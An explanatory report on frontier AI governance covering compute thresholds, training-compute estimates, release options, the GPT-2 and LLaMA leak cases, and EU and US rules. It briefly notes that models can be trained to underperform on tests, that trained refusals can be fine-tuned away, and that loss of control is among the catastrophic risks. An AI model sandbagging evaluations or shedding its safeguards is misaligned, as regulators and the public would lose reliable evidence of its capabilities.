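# Compute thresholds, gated access and open weights in the governance of frontier AI

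## Training compute, hosted access and published weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Governments and developers use three main tools to decide which of these models get special scrutiny and who may use them. Under a compute threshold, legal duties apply to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations and the United States at 10^26. Access gating limits who may use a model that stays on the developer's servers, or which of its abilities they may use. The third tool is the decision to publish or withhold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

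### Weights, training and use

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the numbers parameters and their arrangement the architecture, but most policy writing calls the numbers weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up about 810 gigabytes. People can run the model themselves if they have those files and enough hardware, and otherwise have to use it through someone who does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code.

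Developers set the weights by training. Software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most of the computation goes into pre-training, which repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training comes next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes how Meta used this stage to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools, and to add safety mitigations.

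Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Heim and Koessler estimate that it typically takes around 1% of the pre-training compute, and that the largest case they knew of took about 14%. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are refusals trained into the weights, and others are filters that the developer runs on inputs and outputs. Somebody who has the weights can fine-tune away the refusals with relatively little compute and run the model without the filters.

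Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Meta used it for Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper on manufacturing defects that builds on that model, reports that Meta pre-trained it using the output scores of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, to keep most of their performance in a model that needs far less hardware. An outsider can also try to distil a developer's model by collecting its answers through an ordinary account.

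Inference is the use of the trained model to compute a reply to a person's prompt, with the weights fixed. One request takes far less computation than training did, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, states that the total for all requests to a widely used system can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating training compute

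The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model the standard estimate of training compute C is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much, 4N. Together that is 6N for each token, and the run covers D tokens.

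Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the figure that Meta gives. The agreement is a weak test of the formula, since Meta may have used the same one. An older model gives a second check. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula yields 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Llama 3.1 405B therefore took about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3. Heim and Koessler offer a more physical yardstick: an Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed. The Llama run would have kept 200,000 such chips busy for a week, and longer in practice, because chips in large clusters do not reach their rated speed.

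N counts only active parameters, which can greatly change the compute estimate. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token uses all of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that still uses the 6ND estimate, lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes an estimated 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times higher and above the European threshold.

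The estimate also omits some compute. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, because it was small for the models they studied. There is no agreed standard for what else the total should include. The Institute for Law & AI article notes that most published figures cover only the final pre-training run, without test runs or fine-tuning. A figure for a distilled model computed from its own N and D also omits any compute its developer used on the larger models it was distilled from.

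### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss followed a power law, falling smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data.

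Scores on practical tests have also risen with training compute. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3 in much the same way on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion version, 6 × 10^24 for the 70-billion version and 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 51.9%, 68.0% and 73.8%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, they scored 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1%. Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which probably narrowed the gaps.

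Loss is predictable, but particular abilities are much less so, which is a problem for regulators. The Institute for Law & AI article gives the example of arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, when early versions scored close to zero and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. The article replies that for many tasks only the exact answer counts, so the jump still matters to anyone who relies on the result. The same would be true of producing a working cyberattack.

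A fixed amount of compute also yields more over time. Research cited in the article finds that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer would need only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that had once taken 10^26. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. They conclude that compute works as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. To set precautions, they favour capability thresholds, levels of measured ability above which duties or limits apply. These track risk more closely than compute does but are harder to measure.

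### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, in place of the two categories, open and closed, often used in debate. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had already developed the idea behind the middle levels, that a developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. The table draws on both papers.

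| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | At most an announcement | Everything |
| Selected partners | Hosted use under an agreement | Sees each partner's use, can change the terms or end access |
| Public hosted access | An app or programming interface (API) | Can log requests, filter them, cap their number, block accounts, replace the model or remove an ability |
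| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the developer's servers | All of the above; can also vet the proposed changes and delete the result |
| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model | Can publish a new version; cannot see or recall existing copies |
| Full release with data and code | A copy and the means to train another | Can publish a new version; cannot stop anyone from rebuilding the model without its safeguards |

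Solaiman counts gradual release as a level of its own, though it is better understood as a schedule for moving down the table.

Shevlane divides a developer's controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing those rules by altering the model or building their own. His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from its own servers. OpenAI allowed uses it considered generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules by monitoring traffic and cutting off violators, and could change the rules later.

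Hosted access is still not fully secure. Solaiman points out that people can attack a system just by sending it queries. An outsider can attempt distillation, and the quota on queries that Shevlane suggests as a defence slows this down. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI began hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

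Still, a developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but no safeguard lets it reverse publication, because other people then have copies. Shevlane argues that this matters because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change after release, as complementary tools appear or more people become inclined to misuse it. He also surveyed technical locks for models that run on users' own hardware, including encrypted weights and weights that stop working if altered, and judged the effort "an uphill struggle". Ordinary computers cannot run the largest models, but this holds back hobbyists more than organisations that can rent a server.

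The case for publishing weights is also strong, and it rests partly on distrust of developers. Solaiman stresses that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, and that hosted access restricts outside research that might expose a model's faults. Shevlane argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so hosting need not leave the developer in charge. He adds that people who can freely download a model are free to use it but have no say in how others use it. Solaiman's objection still holds where nobody has built the institutions to set those access rules.

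### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, out of concern about misuse. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it spaced out the releases to allow time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change the plan. At each step, OpenAI could withhold only the versions it had not yet published.

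OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to publish. This is an early use of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its report is only weakly reassuring, because the company could not observe downloaded copies.

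During those nine months, several outsiders tried to replicate GPT-2, and CSET reports that some succeeded in whole or in part. Withholding weights works only until somebody else publishes an equally good model. This delay is the open-closed lag, the time the best open-weight model takes to match what the best closed model could do. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI chose which files to share but kept no control over their use, and holding back the larger models withheld their harmless abilities along with the risky ones.

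Meta tried a narrower form of gated access with LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, it offered the models under a noncommercial licence and said it would grant researchers access case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Approved researchers received the weights themselves. About a week later, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Solaiman's paper, published the same month as LLaMA, had described the weakness: the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor whether approved users send the weights to others.

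Meta defended its approach and asked websites to take the copies down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes one such request, sent to the code-hosting site GitHub on copyright grounds. A takedown removes a file from one site but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

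In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask what risk assessment it had done (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They granted that open models help research and competition, but argued that, at least for the time being, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively in response to abuse. They warned of spam, fraud and malware, but cited little actual harm from LLaMA beyond automated chats on Tinder. Training the leaked 65-billion-parameter version took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. Meta later deliberately published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about seventy times as much compute to train.

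### When each tool acts

A compute threshold can take effect earliest, before training starts, because a developer chooses the model size N and the amount of training data D when it plans the run. It can then estimate the training compute C and notify a regulator in advance. Capability tests need a trained model, so a capability threshold applies between training and release. The developer also decides in that interval whether to publish the weights, and if it publishes, it makes that decision only once for each model. Once the model is in use, access gating applies to every request for as long as the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.

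## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union to document it. General-purpose models are those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies have heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", and the most concrete criterion for that class is training compute above 10^25 FLOP. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that the European Commission, the Union's executive, wants companies with such models to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

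### From training compute to systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the rule as amended up to 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will meet that definition, so Article 51 presumes that it does if the cumulative computation used for training is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

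The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it, so the duty can arise before training starts. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, it rejects the argument and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

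The Commission can also designate a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, measured capabilities, access to tools, the number of end users and reach in the European market. The Act presumes that a model has this reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

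Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. As of late 2026, it does not seem to have published one, so outsiders have to infer from published figures which models the rules cover.

### The duties, and where the open-source exemption ends

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the articles on duties. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for a model with systemic risk:

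- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, the technical documentation and the information for other companies. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption ends when a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

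Meta's Llama 3 family falls on both sides of that boundary. The 8-billion and 70-billion versions took less than 10^25 FLOP, so both could benefit from the exemption if Meta's licence met the conditions. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could not. The mixture-of-experts model Trinity Large has about as many total parameters as the largest Llama but took less compute than the threshold, so it could also qualify unless the Commission designates it. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that models already on the market by then, which would include the Llama 3 models, have a transition period.

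Article 55 does not forbid a provider to publish weights, but it changes what the provider must do first. Nobody can recall published weights, so any mitigation under the second duty must either be in place before release or keep working once other people have the weights. The cybersecurity duty fits open weights less well. It makes sense during training and testing, when someone could steal a model that the developer might still decide to withhold, but it protects little once the weights are public.

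### Which operations count

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on applying these rules set a second, much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a model normally qualifies if it took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, can generate language, images from text or video from text, and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A large weather model would not qualify because its task is too narrow. A model below 10^23 may still qualify if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23, would have qualified, as would the larger version of LLaMA that leaked in 2023.

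Both thresholds raise the question of what to include in the total. Recital 111 of the Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, covers the computation used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B covers only pre-training, so the total under the Act would be somewhat higher. If a developer used a model of that size to generate a trillion tokens of training text, this would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the pre-training run, because generating text needs only the forward pass. The share could be much larger for a small model trained largely on a big model's output.

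Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that a threshold on the wider total has no empirical basis, because the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training. They add that fine-tuning usually uses too little compute to change the result, and that developers do it so often that recalculating each time would be a burden. The point about size holds only while post-training stays small. The large gains they attribute to post-training are also a fair argument for the Act's wider count.

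Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. If each of them became a provider, thousands of small firms would have to comply, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines explains that they do so only in exceptional cases. The guidelines use a one-third rule: a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification takes more than a third of the training compute of the original. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP the limit is

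(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A typical fine-tuning run would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and even one at 14% of pre-training compute would take 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half the limit. A firm that exceeded the limit would have used more than 10^25 FLOP on the modification alone.

If a model is just below the systemic-risk threshold, a modified version could cross it, provided the original training run counts towards the new model's total. For an original that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a firm would pass the one-third limit at 3 × 10^24, bringing the combined total to 1.2 × 10^25.

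The one-third rule keeps the burden off small firms, but it does not cover the modification that worries safety researchers most, removing a model's trained refusals, because this takes far less than a third of the model's training compute. Somebody who does this to Llama 3.1 405B and uploads the result does not become the provider of the new version, although it may be more dangerous than Meta's.

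### Why 10^25

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that at the time only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. When Heim and Koessler counted the models above the threshold in July 2024, one developer had officially reported a training compute figure that high, for Inflection-2. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it, and there may have been a handful more. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

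Heim and Koessler describe roughly three options for a regulator choosing a threshold in 2024. A threshold of 10^26 operations would apply only to models larger than any that then existed, whose abilities nobody had seen. A threshold of 10^24 would leave a wide margin of safety but burden many developers whose models turned out to be harmless. The European threshold of 10^25 covered the leading models of the day. Developers had reported that these models lacked dangerous abilities, but some tests had shown early warning signs, and a government might reasonably want to check the developers' reports.

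The threshold therefore reflects the compute used to train the largest models when legislators wrote the law, rather than a measured level of danger. Recital 111, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, calls it an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust and supplement with measures of capability.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by linking compute to capability, and capability to risk. A more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it for worse purposes or rely on it in more important settings. Both links are loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They prefer it as a first filter because better measures are much harder to use.

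Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer knows it before there is a model to test. A regulator can therefore ask for strong security during the training run, when the weights might already be worth stealing. A cloud company can also confirm how much computing it supplied without seeing the training data or the model's design.

A developer can evade the threshold by using less compute, but with a given architecture and training method, this produces a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a developer can choose convenient tests or train the model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler see gains from better algorithms as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction is reasonable when judging a developer's intentions, but it is of little help to a regulator who cares about what the model can do. Distillation also lets a developer stay below the threshold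 with less loss of capability if the regulator does not count the compute used for the larger model.

Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a compute threshold tends to exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. These estimates exclude staff and experiments, and Heim and Koessler call the rental price they used optimistic. A fixed threshold protects small developers less over time, because the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $7 million run would cost less than $2 million four years later.

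They compare the idea with other laws that begin with a simple number. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies a contaminant's ecological risk in depth only if its concentration passes a set level. Both thresholds select cases for closer study without establishing that those cases are dangerous.

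For the same reason, Heim and Koessler want compute to trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to lift, such as notification and testing, and would base lasting precautions on the test results. Most of the Act's duties fit this approach. Notification and incident reports give the Commission information, and evaluation makes companies look for risks. The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model go further, but Heim and Koessler think codes of practice could make the required measures depend on what the evaluations find. They also think providers could use the right of rebuttal to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. That right may be of limited use in practice, since Article 52 allows rebuttal only "exceptionally" and it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

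The code of practice appeared on 10 July 2025. According to Arab 48, independent experts drafted it, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

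A threshold chosen to capture a handful of leading models will capture many more if it is not raised as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a median of 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

They built the forecast from a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. First they projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They got that rate by averaging a detailed industry forecast of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3, giving the industry forecast three times the weight. Next they assumed that developers would use 40% of that computing to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

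The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. Historically, the largest models have consistently used most of it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for about 90% of training compute, and the next tenfold band for about 9%. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest single model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They then drew models at random from each size band until the band's share of compute was used up, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

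The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two result columns are running totals, while the last covers only each year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
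| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The model's figure for the end of 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. Kumar and Manning also tested the model on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside its 90% interval. They take this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it seems because they had used data from the same years to set the model's parameters. The test also could not check the larger uncertainty, which is the future growth of computing.

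The AI Act will not cover exactly the models in the forecast. Some of the 165 will never reach the European market, some came out before the duties began, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. The forecast could also be too low, because the database leaves out obscure models and firms that modify a model heavily can become providers as well. The upward direction seems fairly safe. Subtracting each median from the next shows the number of new models above 10^25 operations rising every year, from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028.

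### A threshold that moves with the largest model

A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning's median estimate, shown in the last column of the table, is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady number that an agency can plan for. They suggest fixing the reference model at the start of each period of, for example, three months, so that developers know the threshold before they train.

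A moving threshold also fits the Act's definition. Heim and Koessler point out that high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, with no date specified, and infer that the threshold should rise with the frontier. The drawback is that a model leaves the strict class when somebody trains a much bigger one, even though the model itself has not changed. If Gemini Ultra could help someone design a weapon, it could still do so after a model with a hundred times its compute appeared. A relative threshold makes sense if the aim is to examine unfamiliar abilities, or if society learns to defend itself against the older ones, but it works badly if danger begins at some fixed level of ability. It would also be hard to apply, because the rule for every developer would depend on the compute used to train the largest model, a figure that may not be public.

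It is unclear whether a fixed threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might instead raise it if the models already above it prove harmless, or if hardware gets cheaper and they want to keep small firms outside its scope. Heim and Koessler criticise Article 51 for grouping algorithmic improvements with hardware efficiency as factors for the Commission to consider, because cheaper chips let more people train a model of a given size but do not make that model more capable.

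The Act leaves the decision to the Commission, which must amend the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation under powers given in the Act) "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's Joint Research Centre organised six expert reports between September 2024 and June 2025, one of them on training compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. On Kumar and Manning's medians, 47 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2027, about as many as had passed 10^25 by the end of 2025, so the change would delay reaching that number of models above the threshold by about two years.

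The Union amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the Article 51 threshold at 10^25. The amending package, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the obligations for general-purpose models continued as planned. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a different threshold.

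### Checking the developers' figures

The scheme depends on a compute total that developers calculate themselves. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check it. A regulator would need to confirm that the reported total is accurate, that the developer has disclosed every relevant run, and that it has not avoided the threshold by distillation or by splitting a run across places that report separately.

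Published weights help only a little in estimating training compute. Anyone can count the parameters in the files, but the estimate also requires the number of training tokens, which outsiders have to take from the developer. For most models, only a large error would matter. Heim and Koessler note that compute for the biggest runs grows about fourfold a year, so the exact method of measurement is rarely critical. A developer that reported half its true figure of 10^26 operations would still be at five times the European threshold. The temptation to underreport is greatest when a model took slightly more than 10^25.

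The most practical check uses cloud companies' records. These companies already log which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work took, mainly for billing. Ansari rates this check as ready to use, but one company's records do not cover what the customer did with a rival cloud company or in its own data centre. Software can also recognise AI training from this kind of data. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power meters can reveal a large computing site, but not whether it is training a language model or simulating the climate.

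Chips with tamper-proof operation counters would give better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are designed for debugging and software can access them, so someone determined to cheat might alter the count. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. That is too slow to help with models now in training.

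In the meantime, the Commission can prescribe under Article 53 how developers measure compute, so that their documentation becomes comparable and verifiable. It can also fine developers that give false information in reply to a formal request. Neither power gives it independent evidence of what happened in a data centre. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

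### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had a year to comply before the Commission could punish them. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order measures to reduce risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In a serious case the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the other powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

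The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab 48 reports that Chinese firms were among the recipients. The Act applies to them if they put a model on the European market, wherever they are based.

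Security incidents have since drawn more attention than compute totals. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent incidents, including their number, their effects on the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' statements alone. It could use them to measure a model's capabilities directly, which is the second stage that Heim and Koessler recommend, but not to find out how much compute the developer had used. The request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no fine under these rules seems to have followed by the beginning of December 2026.

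The strongest sanctions will be less effective against open-weight models. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a hosted model, the developer can switch off access in Europe the same day. If the model's weights are open, the order can only stop the developer from distributing more copies, though a fine can still hurt the company.

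## The American line at 10^26 operations

The United States set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's. The number first appeared in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It remains in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which also take the developer's size into account.

### The executive order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them (Federal Register, 2023). These were general models that could also threaten security. A company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attackers. It also had to report the results of red-teaming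 (adversarial testing), including any tests on biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication.

The order set provisional thresholds that the department could replace. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order gives no reason for either number. A separate biological threshold makes sense because models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The general threshold was about twice the estimated training compute of Gemini Ultra, so it was aimed at the next generation of models.

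Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal links. At its rated speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The order also directed the department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on such a cluster. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, notes that developers might avoid rules about single data centres by spreading a training run over several. This would not avoid the duty to report a model, which applied wherever the computation took place.

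The Commerce Department used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Rule, an export-control rule of January 2025.

### Three state laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which combined the 10^26 figure with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three academics to lead the study that became the California report. A year later he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of that law.

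California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a firm that only fine-tunes another developer's model seems to fall outside the definition. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

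Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report such a risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it secures unreleased weights.

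The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The law disregards information that people can already find from a source other than a foundation model. This is stricter than the usual idea of marginal risk, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to another company's equally dangerous one.

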